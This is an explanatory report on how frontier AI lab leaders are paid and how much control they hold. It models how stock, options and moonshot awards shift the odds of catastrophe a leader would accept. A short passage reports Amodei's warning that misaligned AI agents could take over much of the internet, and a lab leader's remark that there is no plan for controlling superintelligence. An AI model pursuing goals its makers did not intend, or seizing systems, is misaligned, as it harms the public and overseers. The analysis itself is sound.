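# Executive Pay and the Acceptance of Tail Risk at Frontier AI Labs

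## Executive pay, tail risk and who bears the loss

Executive pay is the money and stock that a company gives its most senior managers. Economists and regulators have studied it for decades, mostly at banks and large listed companies, because the way managers are paid can change which risks they find worth taking. The same is now a concern at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their leaders decide how fast to build new systems, how long to test them and when to release them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A leader who gains from an early release, but would bear only a small part of the loss if it went wrong, has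 a financial reason to accept a risk that the people exposed to it might refuse.

### How companies pay their leaders

The chief executive of a large technology company usually receives a fixed cash salary and often a cash bonus that depends on the year's results, but both tend to be small next to the stock awards. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose that price is $100. If the share rises to $150, the holder can buy at $100 and gain $50. If it falls to $60, the option is worthless, and the holder loses nothing more if it falls to $1. Economists call this kind of pay convex because it rises more with a gain than it falls with an equal loss, so it rewards volatility. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a company's promise to deliver a share once the holder has met set conditions. Its value follows the share price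 in both directions, down to zero.

Some boards go further and offer a "moonshot", a very large stock award that pays out only if the company hits ambitious targets. Rick Smith, who runs the Taser maker Axon, earned compensation valued at $165 million in 2024 after the company's market value grew from $2.5 billion to $13.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). His wife thought a second seven-year plan was too risky because he could work for years and get little. That risk is real, but no plan of this kind can leave an executive owing money for harm done to others.

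Stock awards usually vest in installments, and the promised shares or options become the holder's own only when they vest. Under a schedule common at technology companies, someone with 48,000 RSUs would own 12,000 after one year and another 1,000 each month until the end of the fourth year, and would forfeit the rest on leaving early.

An executive may own shares without being free to sell them. Private companies have no public market for their stock, so holders mostly have to wait for the company to arrange a sale to investors. After a company lists its shares, insiders usually have to hold theirs for some months, and even then they may not trade on important information that the public lacks. Once a leader's stock has vested, they have less reason to stay, but until they can sell it they still lose money if the share price falls. After they sell, the cash is largely safe even if the company's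 models later cause harm.

Severance is what a company pays an executive on dismissal, often cash plus early vesting of some of the stock. Other arrangements keep pay at risk for longer. Deferral holds back earned pay for a fixed number of years. Malus lets the company cancel pay it has not yet delivered, and clawback lets it recover pay after delivery. Inside debt is pay that the company owes the executive much as it would owe a lender, such as an unsecured pension. If the company fails, the executive has to claim the pension alongside other creditors, and the pension does not grow when the share price rises.

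### Tail risk

A tail risk is a small probability of a very large loss, named after the thin end, or tail, of a probability distribution. For example, a bank might borrow money to buy mortgage securities that pay half a percentage point more than the interest on its borrowing. In most years the bank earns the difference and its managers collect bonuses on it. But if house prices fall nationwide and the securities lose a fifth of their value, the loss equals forty years of those profits.

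An AI lab could release a model that helps millions of people with ordinary work and also helps one of them make and spread a pathogen that kills a great many others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) described this danger when models were far weaker than they are now. It cited the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800 by the paper's figures. Few people have the training to create new pathogens, and the paper argued that AI assistants could raise that number by orders of magnitude.

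Such risks are awkward for anyone setting pay because the years before the disaster look like success. The bank with the dangerous securities reports better profits than its cautious rival until prices fall. If nobody was going to misuse a lab's model that year, a lab that spends three extra months on safety tests has nothing to show its shareholders for them.

### Two gaps between those who decide and those who lose

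A company's managers and shareholders want somewhat different things, which economists call the agency problem. Managers act on the shareholders' behalf but know more about the business, and they may use that freedom to build an empire, avoid hard work or protect their jobs. They may also take less risk than shareholders want. An executive whose salary, reputation and savings all depend on one company may turn down a gamble that an investor with hundreds of holdings would welcome. Companies usually respond by paying managers in stock and options, which lets managers gain when shareholders do and is partly meant to make them take more risk.

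Limited liability creates a further gap between shareholders and everyone else a disaster would harm. Under this legal rule, shareholders can lose only what they put into their shares. Suppose a company worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of harm. Its shareholders lose their $50 billion, and the other $450 billion falls on the injured, or on any insurers and governments that step in. A disaster a tenth the size would cost the shareholders just as much. They would also gain nothing by paying for a safeguard that cut the harm from $500 billion to $100 billion, although it would spare other people $400 billion.

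Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it has caused. The threat of a court judgment gives such a party no reason to avoid damages beyond what it can pay. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists this as one of three main reasons frontier AI companies underinvest in safety, along with the race between them and slow regulation.

The potential losses are large even for these companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents, whose goals differ from those their makers intended, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's funds in hand at $131 billion. Its stock market listing could value it at $2 trillion,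 according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But that valuation may overstate what the company could pay after such a disaster, because it mostly reflects expected future profits, which could then be much lower. Insurance may not cover the loss either. Anthropic told investors, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

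Pay reform usually addresses only the gap between the interests of managers and shareholders. Shareholder votes on pay, larger stock grants and longer vesting all aim to make managers care about the company's long-run value. This helps somewhat with tail risk, since a catastrophe would destroy that value. But a manager who thinks exactly like a shareholder will ignore any losses beyond what the company is worth. If managers were more cautious than shareholders to begin with, aligning the two can widen the gap between managers' interests and the public's.

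Anthropic's legal form is one attempt to address the wider problem. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before first selling shares to the American public, states on its cover pages that this duty extends to "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". The duty binds directors whatever their pay rewards, but Delaware law lets only shareholders, not the people affected, sue to enforce it.

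### How likely a catastrophe is

Nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened, so the available figures are judgments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent set. It used a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 specialists recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. For each kind of AI risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

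If companies and governments carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. When the panel assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, both averages fell to about 12%. The categories overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

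There are good reasons to think these numbers are too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Saeri and colleagues raise both points. They also note that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for far deadlier events, on the order of 800 million deaths. By contrast, the internet takeover that Amodei described would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study on its financial cost alone, even if nobody died. Still, if the panel overstated the danger from weapons and cyberattacks tenfold, the chance would be about 2% in five years, which few other industries would accept.

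The same experts rated who is exposed to each risk and who ought to deal with it. On five-point scales, they gave the developers of general-purpose AI 4 to 5 for responsibility but typically 3 to 4 for vulnerability, because developers are exposed more to lawsuits, regulators and reputational damage than to the direct harm. AI users and the affected public scored 4 to 5 for vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues describe this mismatch as moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss. Limited liability creates the same gap between those who take the risk and those who would be hurt.

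Some leaders of the labs have put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). When a US senator asked Elon Musk, who runs xAI, about killer robots annihilating humanity in March 2025, he answered "20% likely, maybe 10%", within five to ten years, according to *AI Industry Leaders*, by the campaign group ControlAI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he was an optimist, Axios reported. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind said only that the risk was "not zero", according to Royle (2026), *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. Below the top level, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above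 10% in September 2026. Axios reported that he also said the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

These statements do not all describe the same event, since "really badly" covers much more than extinction. They are also not based on any method. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10% to 20%, says anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess", and that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers the outcome much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The leaders' figures therefore deserve little weight as forecasts, but they are better evidence of what the leaders believe. Those beliefs matter for a study of incentives because leaders weigh a gamble by the odds they perceive. Companies may take a different tone with investors. Mowshowitz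 complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in its S-1 and plays down the danger.

Amodei has since objected to the idea of a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices about which safeguards to build, how carefully to train a model, and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, the case for looking at pay gets stronger, because a leader's financial interests could sway those choices.

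### Four features of pay

Vesting schedules and limits on sales determine how much of a leader's stock is still at stake when a hidden danger comes to light. Severance reduces a leader's financial loss from being dismissed, which could make the leader more reckless or could make it easier to report bad news and cancel a project. Equity concentration is how much of a leader's wealth, or of a company's shares, sits in one holding. It gives a leader more to lose if the company fails and sometimes enough votes to overrule everyone else. Tenure affects whether a leader expects to still be in the post when a slow-building risk does its damage.

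No study measures the effect of any of these features on the risks that AI labs take, because frontier labs are few, several have spent most of their existence as private companies with little duty to disclose pay, and the catastrophe has not occurred. The evidence has to come from other industries, above all from banks before 2008, where researchers could see both what executives earned and what their companies later lost. That evidence is more informative about losses to the company and its shareholders than about harm to everyone else.

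## What the leaders of frontier labs are paid and control

Anthropic discloses more about its leaders' finances than any other specialist AI lab, because it went public in November 2026 and had to publish what its directors and top officers earn and own. OpenAI is still private and discloses much less. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft publish these figures for the group chief executive, but usually not for the person who runs the AI work.

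### Pay at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made $18 million in 2025, and his sister Daniela, its president and board chair, made $16.4 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026). He made more than the heads of Alphabet and Amazon but less than the heads of Oracle and Nvidia. Chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500 made $22.8 million on average.

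Most of this was stock. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports a 2025 salary of $654,167 for each of the siblings, plus stock and options that the company valued in its S-1 filing at about $13 million. This is a few million dollars less than the Reuters totals. Reuters mentions other compensation besides stock, which may explain the difference. Both salaries rose to $1.4 million in July 2026.

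The 2026 grants are far larger. Each sibling received about 1.4 million stock options and 2.4 million RSUs in February, then another 537,000 RSUs in July. The RSUs turn into shares only if Anthropic goes public, which it has now done, and the holder still works there when each quarterly installment falls due over the next several years. The RSUs from those two grants are worth about $244 million per person at $83, the price at which Anthropic sold its shares, not counting any gain on the options. Neither Reuters nor Gerut mentions a condition based on sales, profit or safety.

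Anthropic publishes pay for only two of its founders because it does not count the other five as executive officers. Those five are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah, who hold titles such as chief compute officer and chief science officer. According to the S-1, all seven founders receive equal compensation and hold the same number of options and RSUs, so for now a founder gains no extra money by becoming chief executive. Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant whom Gerut interviewed, called the equal pay unusual and said that pay normally comes to reflect rank as awards vest.

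### The founders' stakes

A year's pay is small compared with what the founders already own. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that each of the seven held between 237 million and 241 million shares after the listing, worth about $20 billion at the November 20 price. Gerut put each stake at 1.4% to 1.5% of the company. The RSUs granted in 2026 equal a little over 1% of such a holding, so a founder who resigned now would forfeit a large sum by ordinary standards but keep almost all of their fortune.

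Almost all of each Anthropic founder's stake is ordinary stock, which rises and falls in value with the share price. When the company filed its S-1, each founder also had 2,185,400 exercisable options and 639,500 RSUs due to vest soon after the listing, but together these made up just over 1% of the stake. In the first week of trading, the shares fell from an opening price of $111.50 on November 19 to a close of $81.91 on November 24. *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (Novaknown, 2026) puts each founder's paper loss between those two prices at about $7 billion. That is nearly 400 times what Dario Amodei earned in 2025.

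All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropy. The pledge is not legally binding, as the company told investors. If every founder honored it at the November 20 price, about $114 billion would go to charity and each would keep roughly $4 billion.

Ordinary employees also have a great deal at stake. Anthropic's staff of roughly 5,300 reportedly held $232 billion in equity on the day of the listing (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million a person, though early employees surely hold much more than recent ones.

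### When Anthropic's insiders can sell

The founders each sold a small part of their stock in the offering, 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million before fees and taxes. For Dario Amodei, this was about 1.4% of his shares. According to Anthropic's pricing announcement (2026), selling stockholders supplied 23.6 million of the 980 million shares then on offer, and the company supplied the rest. One director, Chris Liddell, bought 60,240 shares at the offering price, for about $5 million.

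A lock-up, the temporary bar on insider sales that usually follows a listing, now covers the insiders' remaining shares. Anthropic's lock-up opens in stages:

| Who | How much they may sell | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, consultants and other non-founder insiders | 10% of their locked-up shares, up to about 315 million in all | First day of trading |
| Larger holders | A first 1.8% of their shares | December 15, 2026 |
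| Employees | A further 35% | After the results for fiscal 2026 |
| The seven founders | 29% of their shares | About 180 days after the debut, in mid-May 2027 |

Some other restricted shares can be resold 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus, in January and early February, with caps and other conditions on each release. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports these dates from the amended filing of November 10.

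The founders therefore wait longer than their staff, but in May they can sell 29% of their shares, which would bring each founder about $5.6 billion at the November 24 price. That is more than the 20% each would keep under the pledge, so a founder could in principle sell the equivalent of their whole personal share within six months of the listing and leave the charities to bear the risk. Nothing suggests that any of them plans to do this, and a founder might equally give shares away first.

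### Who votes at Anthropic

At most companies, an owner who sells stock gives up votes along with it. Anthropic has separated the two. The S-1 from Anthropic describes five kinds of shares with different rights:

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
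| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The single Class F share lets the founders decide most shareholder votes, including the election of every director whom the Trust does not choose. Issuing new stock cannot dilute it. Each founder has one vote in the company that holds the share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain members of that company for 90 days. A founder can give away 98% of their stock and still help decide how the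 share is voted.

Ben Mann, an early leader whom Anthropic still considers it fair to call a co-founder, is not among the seven founders in this arrangement (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Dario Amodei votes more shares than he owns because he also votes the Anthropic stock of two charities, according to the filing's exhibits (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

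Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, to keep the company to its public purpose. Lichtenberg lists four trustees and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

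Because a company's board appoints and dismisses its chief executive, the directors elected by the Trust could remove Dario Amodei as chief executive if they acted together. The founders' share could not block that vote, though the founders could still elect him to one of the other board seats. In practice, the Trust's power depends on who sits on the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the Trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October 2026, before the listing. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of them the Amodeis. In a tie, the chief executive had the deciding vote.

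Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The employees, whose votes would then count, own a great deal of stock. He expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

### OpenAI

Unlike the other leaders of frontier labs, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has no direct stake in his company. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still explaining his lack of equity in October 2026, in an interview with Vanity Fair. He also said in the interview that if the share price drops, "then it falls". His salary is also small. OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 lists his pay as $76,001.

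This could change. In 2024 several news organizations reported that OpenAI's board was discussing giving Altman a stake of about 7%. He received none in the company's October 2025 restructuring, and no grant appears to have followed. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion around that time, so a 7% stake would have been worth $35 billion. An executive who expects such a grant already has some reason to care about the share price, but outsiders can't tell whether Altman expects one.

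Sam Altman is rich from investments outside OpenAI, some of which depend on the growth of AI or on business with OpenAI. In 2021 he put $375 million into Helion, a company trying to use nuclear fusion to generate electricity, which operators of AI data centers would be eager to buy. He and entities connected with him held about 8.7% of Reddit, according to its 2024 prospectus, and Reddit later agreed to supply OpenAI with data. A legal judgment that bankrupted OpenAI would not by itself take any of these investments from him, though he would lose his position and probably much of his reputation.

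OpenAI's staff, by contrast, hold a lot of stock. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that their stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. OpenAI used to make new employees wait a year before any of their stock vested. It cut the wait to six months, then dropped it in December 2025, in a market where rivals try to poach researchers within weeks of their arrival.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that grew out of the original organization, has formal control. It appoints and can remove the commercial company's directors, who can dismiss Altman. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in stock and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year. Its directors do not personally own these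 holdings, but what the Foundation can spend on charitable work depends heavily on OpenAI's share price.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards in the months before it went public in June 2026. He loses the shares if set conditions are not met. Both awards require SpaceX to reach certain market values. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centers in space. Gerut estimates that the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion if Musk meets all the goals.

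Those sums imply a share price of roughly $500 to $540. SpaceX opened at $150 on its first day of trading, so the price would have to more than triple. Musk gets nothing from the awards if SpaceX falls short of the conditions, whether it misses by a little or collapses. Axon used the same "moonshot" design for Rick Smith, but Musk's awards are several thousand times larger. The space data centers link one award directly to AI, since their main purpose is to run AI models.

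The awards come on top of a large holding of ordinary SpaceX stock, which does lose value when the share price falls. Before SpaceX absorbed xAI, filings with the US communications regulator showed that Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. The merger and the public offering have since changed the exact numbers. A shareholder with a majority of the votes can choose the directors, so nobody can dismiss Musk against his will as long as he holds a majority. An xAI researcher who thought a model was too dangerous to release could not appeal to a board independent of Musk.

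### Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

At Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, the frontier model is one product among many. Advertising brought in about three quarters of Alphabet's revenue in 2024 and 98% of Meta's, while Microsoft earns most of its money from business software and cloud computing. A failed model would barely reduce the chief executive's pay unless it damaged the rest of the business, and a successful one moves the share price by less than it would at Anthropic. But the parent company has far more to lose if a court holds it liable for a disaster.

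Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, receives most of his stock in large grants every three years, so his reported pay for any single year is misleading. Alphabet reported $226 million for 2022 and $10.7 million for 2024. Pichai has little voting power. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, which have given them just over half of all votes, so the board would need their consent to replace him. Alphabet does not have to publish the pay of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and has not disclosed what he earns or whether any of it depends on releasing models on time.

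Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 at Meta and receives no stock awards. The company reported $27 million in compensation for him in 2024, nearly all of it for security and private travel. His incentive comes from owning about 13% of Meta, and he can sell his shares whenever insider trading rules allow. Some of those shares carry extra votes, which gives him about 61% of the votes, so other shareholders cannot outvote him. Meta's reports on executive pay do not include the pay of Alexandr Wang, its AI chief.

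Microsoft is closest to the ordinary pattern of executive pay and control. It paid Satya Nadella $96.5 million in the year to June 2025, mostly in stock and partly dependent on performance targets. He owns a tiny fraction of the shares, each of which has one vote, and the board can dismiss him. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring, so Nadella gains from OpenAI's growth in a way that Altman does not.

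### How the leaders compare

The listed companies are all subject to clawback rules that the US stock exchanges adopted in 2023. A company that has to correct its accounts must recover any bonus or stock that executives received because of the wrong figures, going back three years. The rules cover awards that depend on financial results or the share price. They do not cover salary, or stock that vests simply because its holder stayed in the job, which is how the founders' RSUs at Anthropic work. They also do not require a company to recover pay because its product hurt people, though a company can adopt a stricter policy of its own.

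| Leader | Size of stake | Shape of payoff | Time to sale | Who can dismiss the leader | Known clawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and the six other founders, Anthropic | About 1.4% each, worth about $20 billion | Nearly all ordinary shares; gains and losses are about equal | 29% from mid-May 2027 | The board, most of which the Trust elects | Exchange rule; does not reach stock that vests with time |
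| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No direct stake | Small salary; outside investments | Nothing to sell | The board, which the Foundation appoints | Exchange rule does not apply to a private company |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | About 42% before the merger, plus 1.3 billion restricted shares | Ordinary shares, plus awards that pay nothing if he misses the goals | Awards only after he meets the goals | Nobody, while he holds most of the votes | Exchange rule |
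| Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | Small | Stock grants, mostly every three years | Once vested | The board, which Page and Brin can together elect | Exchange rule |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Alphabet's management | Undisclosed |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | About 13% | Ordinary shares | At any time, within insider-trading rules | Nobody, while he holds most of the votes | Exchange rule, but he has no stock awards to recover |
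| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Well under 0.1% | Stock grants, partly dependent on targets | Once vested | The board | Exchange rule |

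## How a pay package changes the value of a gamble

Altman, Musk and Anthropic's founders have such different holdings that their financial reasons to take the same risk could differ widely. A made-up case shows how large the differences can be.

Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion and its leader holds $20 billion of its stock. The company has a new model almost ready. If it finishes its safety tests, its value stays the same. If it releases the model early, its value rises by 10%, but with probability p the model instead causes a disaster that destroys the company and does $10 trillion of harm to other people.

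### The break-even probability

If all goes well, the leader's stock gains $2 billion. In a disaster, the leader loses all $20 billion. The average result of an early release, in billions of dollars, is therefore

(1 − p) × 2 − p × 20

which is above zero as long as p is below 2/22, or 9.1%. This is the break-even probability, the highest chance of disaster at which a gamble still pays for the person deciding. For any gamble with one good and one bad outcome, it equals

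gain ÷ (gain + loss)

A risk-neutral leader, who cares only about the average result, would release the model at a 9% chance of disaster and wait at 10%. The decision depends on the leader's own estimate of that chance, so an overconfident leader might go ahead when the true chance is well above 9.1%.

The shareholders as a group would gain $150 billion or lose $1.5 trillion, so their break-even probability is also 9.1%. Paying this leader in stock therefore works as boards intend, since the leader and the shareholders would make the same choice. But the company and outsiders together would gain $150 billion or lose $11.5 trillion, so their break-even probability is only 1.3%. At a 5% chance of disaster, the leader gains $0.9 billion on average, while the company and outsiders together lose more than $430 billion.

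The 1.3% figure counts only benefits to shareholders, which is a strong assumption. If getting the model early were worth $1 trillion to its users, the combined figure would also be 9.1%, and the leader's financial interest would match the public's. But $1 trillion seems too high for avoiding a delay of a few months, because users would still get most of the benefits later.

### Sales, options and targets

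If the harm takes a year to appear, the leader could meanwhile sell half the stock at the higher price for $11 billion. A disaster would then cost the leader $9 billion instead of $20 billion, and the break-even probability would double to 2/11, or 18.2%. A leader who sold 91% of the stake would have $20 billion in cash, so the gamble could not leave them with less than they started with, however likely the disaster, unless a clawback could reach the proceeds.

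Options remove the leader's potential loss even if the leader sells no shares. Suppose that, instead of stock, the leader has options to buy $20 billion of shares at today's price, and the options are about to expire. They are worth nothing now, and would be worth $2 billion after a successful release and nothing after a disaster. The leader therefore gains on average from the gamble at any p below 1. Even at a 99% chance of disaster, the average gain is $20 million.

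Options with a lower fixed price behave more like shares. If the leader could buy at half of today's price, the options would already have substantial value, and the break-even probability would be 16.7%. If the leader could buy at a tenth of today's price, the break-even probability would be 10%, close to the figure for stock.

Awards with ambitious targets do the opposite. In *Swinging for the Fences*, Larcker, Seru and Tayan (2026) examined 40 awards that 28 chief executives received between 2016 and 2022 in pay packages worth $100 million or more. They compare such awards to options to buy stock at a fixed price far above the market price. The executive earns little from a moderate improvement and a lot from an extreme success, so an executive who expects to miss the target has a reason to gamble. Many do miss, and among the awards that had ended, the median executive received 25% of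 the value expected at the start.

Suppose the leader in the made-up case keeps the $20 billion of stock and also has an award that pays $5 billion if the company's value reaches $1.65 trillion. The early release would raise the value just enough to reach that target. The leader could now gain $7 billion and still lose $20 billion, so the break-even probability rises from 9.1% to 25.9%. Musk holds a similar combination of stock and an award, with further conditions.

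### Leaders who dislike risk

Few people would bet their whole fortune on a gamble just because it paid off on average. Economists often describe this caution with log utility, which assumes that a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion then adds as much satisfaction as going from $10 billion to $20 billion, and losing nearly everything causes a very large drop.

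Suppose the leader has log utility and $1 billion outside the company. Total wealth is $21 billion without the gamble, $23 billion if it succeeds and $1 billion after a disaster. The leader is indifferent when

(1 − p) × ln 23 + p × ln 1 = ln 21

which gives a p of 2.9%. This cautious leader would accept less than a third of the risk that a risk-neutral one would, but still more than twice the 1.3% that suits everyone together.

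| Who decides, and what they have at stake | Gain | Loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with $20 billion of stock, held throughout | $2 billion | $20 billion | 9.1% |
| Same leader, half the stock sold before the harm appears | $2 billion | $9 billion | 18.2% |
| Leader with expiring options at today's price | $2 billion | None | Any p below 100% |
| Leader with stock held throughout, log utility and $1 billion of other wealth | $2 billion | $20 billion | 2.9% |
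| Company and outsiders together | $150 billion | $11.5 trillion | 1.3% |

The cautious leader's break-even probability depends heavily on how much money the leader holds outside the company. It would be 5.5% with $10 billion outside and 1.2% with only $10 million. The 1.2% is slightly below the combined break-even probability for everyone, but the closeness is a coincidence. If the disaster did $100 trillion of harm to others, the combined probability would fall to about 0.15%, but the leader's would not change, because none of the extra harm falls on the leader.

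Selling stock early also matters more to a cautious leader than to a risk-neutral one. If the leader with log utility could sell half the stock before the harm appeared, a disaster would leave $12 billion instead of $1 billion. The break-even probability would rise from 2.9% to 14%, because the leader would no longer risk losing almost everything, which was the main reason for caution.

All of these figures assume that the leader survives the disaster and cares about being poorer afterwards.

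### What it would take to close the gap

To lower the highest chance of loss that a risk-neutral stockholder would accept from 9.1% to 1.3%, a pay plan has to change the loss, the gain or both. With the gain fixed at $2 billion, the leader would have to risk losing about $153 billion. That is more than seven times the leader's stake, and a contract cannot collect money the leader does not have. With the loss fixed at $20 billion, the gain would have to fall by 87%, to about $0.26 billion.

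The important quantity is the ratio of loss to gain, which is about 77 to 1 for the company and outsiders together but 10 to 1 for the leader. A plan could also match the two ratios by doubling the leader's possible loss to $40 billion and cutting the gain to about $0.52 billion. But few leaders can put much more at risk than they already own, so most of the change has to come from reducing the gain.

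A board can reduce a leader's gain by leaving out bonuses for early releases and awards tied to the share price, but it can't easily take back the rise in the value of shares that a founder already owns. A broad cut would also discourage good work. Suppose a different project could raise the company's value by 10% or bankrupt it without hurting anyone else. Shareholders would want to accept up to a 9.1% chance of failure, but a leader who kept only $0.26 billion of the gain would refuse anything above 1.3%. A good plan would have to reduce the reward for dangerous releases in particular, which requires someone to know which releases are dangerous.

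### Delta, vega and cautious managers

Researchers usually describe pay packages with two numbers. Delta is the change in the value of an executive's stock and options when the share price rises by 1%. Vega is the change in that value when the share price's annual volatility rises, usually by one percentage point. The leader with $20 billion of stock has a delta of $200 million. Their vega is zero, because bigger swings in both directions do not change what a share is worth today.

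Options gain value as the share price becomes more volatile (positive vega) because their payoff grows as the share price rises above the exercise price but can't fall below zero (convexity). For example, an option to buy a share at $100 pays $5 on average if the share is equally likely to end at $90 or $110, but $25 if it is equally likely to end at $50 or $150. The average share price is $100 in both cases.

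An option with years left to run has value even before the share price rises, so its holder has something to lose. Suppose the leader's options on $20 billion of shares had five years left, and the share price had a volatility of 50% a year. The Black-Scholes formula, ignoring interest and dividends, values them at about $8.5 billion, with a delta of about $140 million and a vega of about $150 million. The early release would add roughly $1.5 billion to their value, and a disaster would wipe them out, so the break-even probability of disaster is about 15%. That is well above the 9.1% for stock, but far below the break-even probability for options about to expire.

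Vega is a poor guide to tail risk. A gamble with a 2% chance of ruin would raise volatility only from 50% to about 52%, and past share prices would show no sign of the danger until the disaster happened.

A manager whose options have a high vega may still avoid risk. The formula gives an option's value to an investor who can diversify or hedge, but an executive may have most of their wealth in one company and no way to hedge. Stephen Ross (2004), in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*, showed that options encourage such a person to take risk by protecting against losses, but also magnify the effect of the share price on their wealth, which may lead a manager who dislikes risk to choose safer projects.

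For example, a manager with log utility has $5 million in savings and options to buy $100 million of shares at half the current price, which are worth $50 million. A new project is equally likely to raise the share price by 30% or cut it by 20%, so the manager's total wealth would go from $55 million to either $85 million or $35 million. The manager values that gamble the same as a certain $54.5 million and turns it down. A manager with the same savings and $50 million of ordinary shares would end up with either $70 million or $45 million, which is as good as a certain $56.1 million, and would accept. Brisley similarly argues that when the share price has risen far above the options' fixed purchase price, the options can lead risk-averse managers to reject profitable projects.

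Options that make a manager refuse an ordinary business risk can also make the same person more willing to accept a small chance of ruin. If the cautious leader of the trillion-dollar company held $20 billion worth of such options instead of $20 billion of stock, an early release would add $4 billion instead of $2 billion, but a disaster would still cost $20 billion, since neither stock nor options can fall below zero. The break-even probability would rise from 2.9% to 5.4%.

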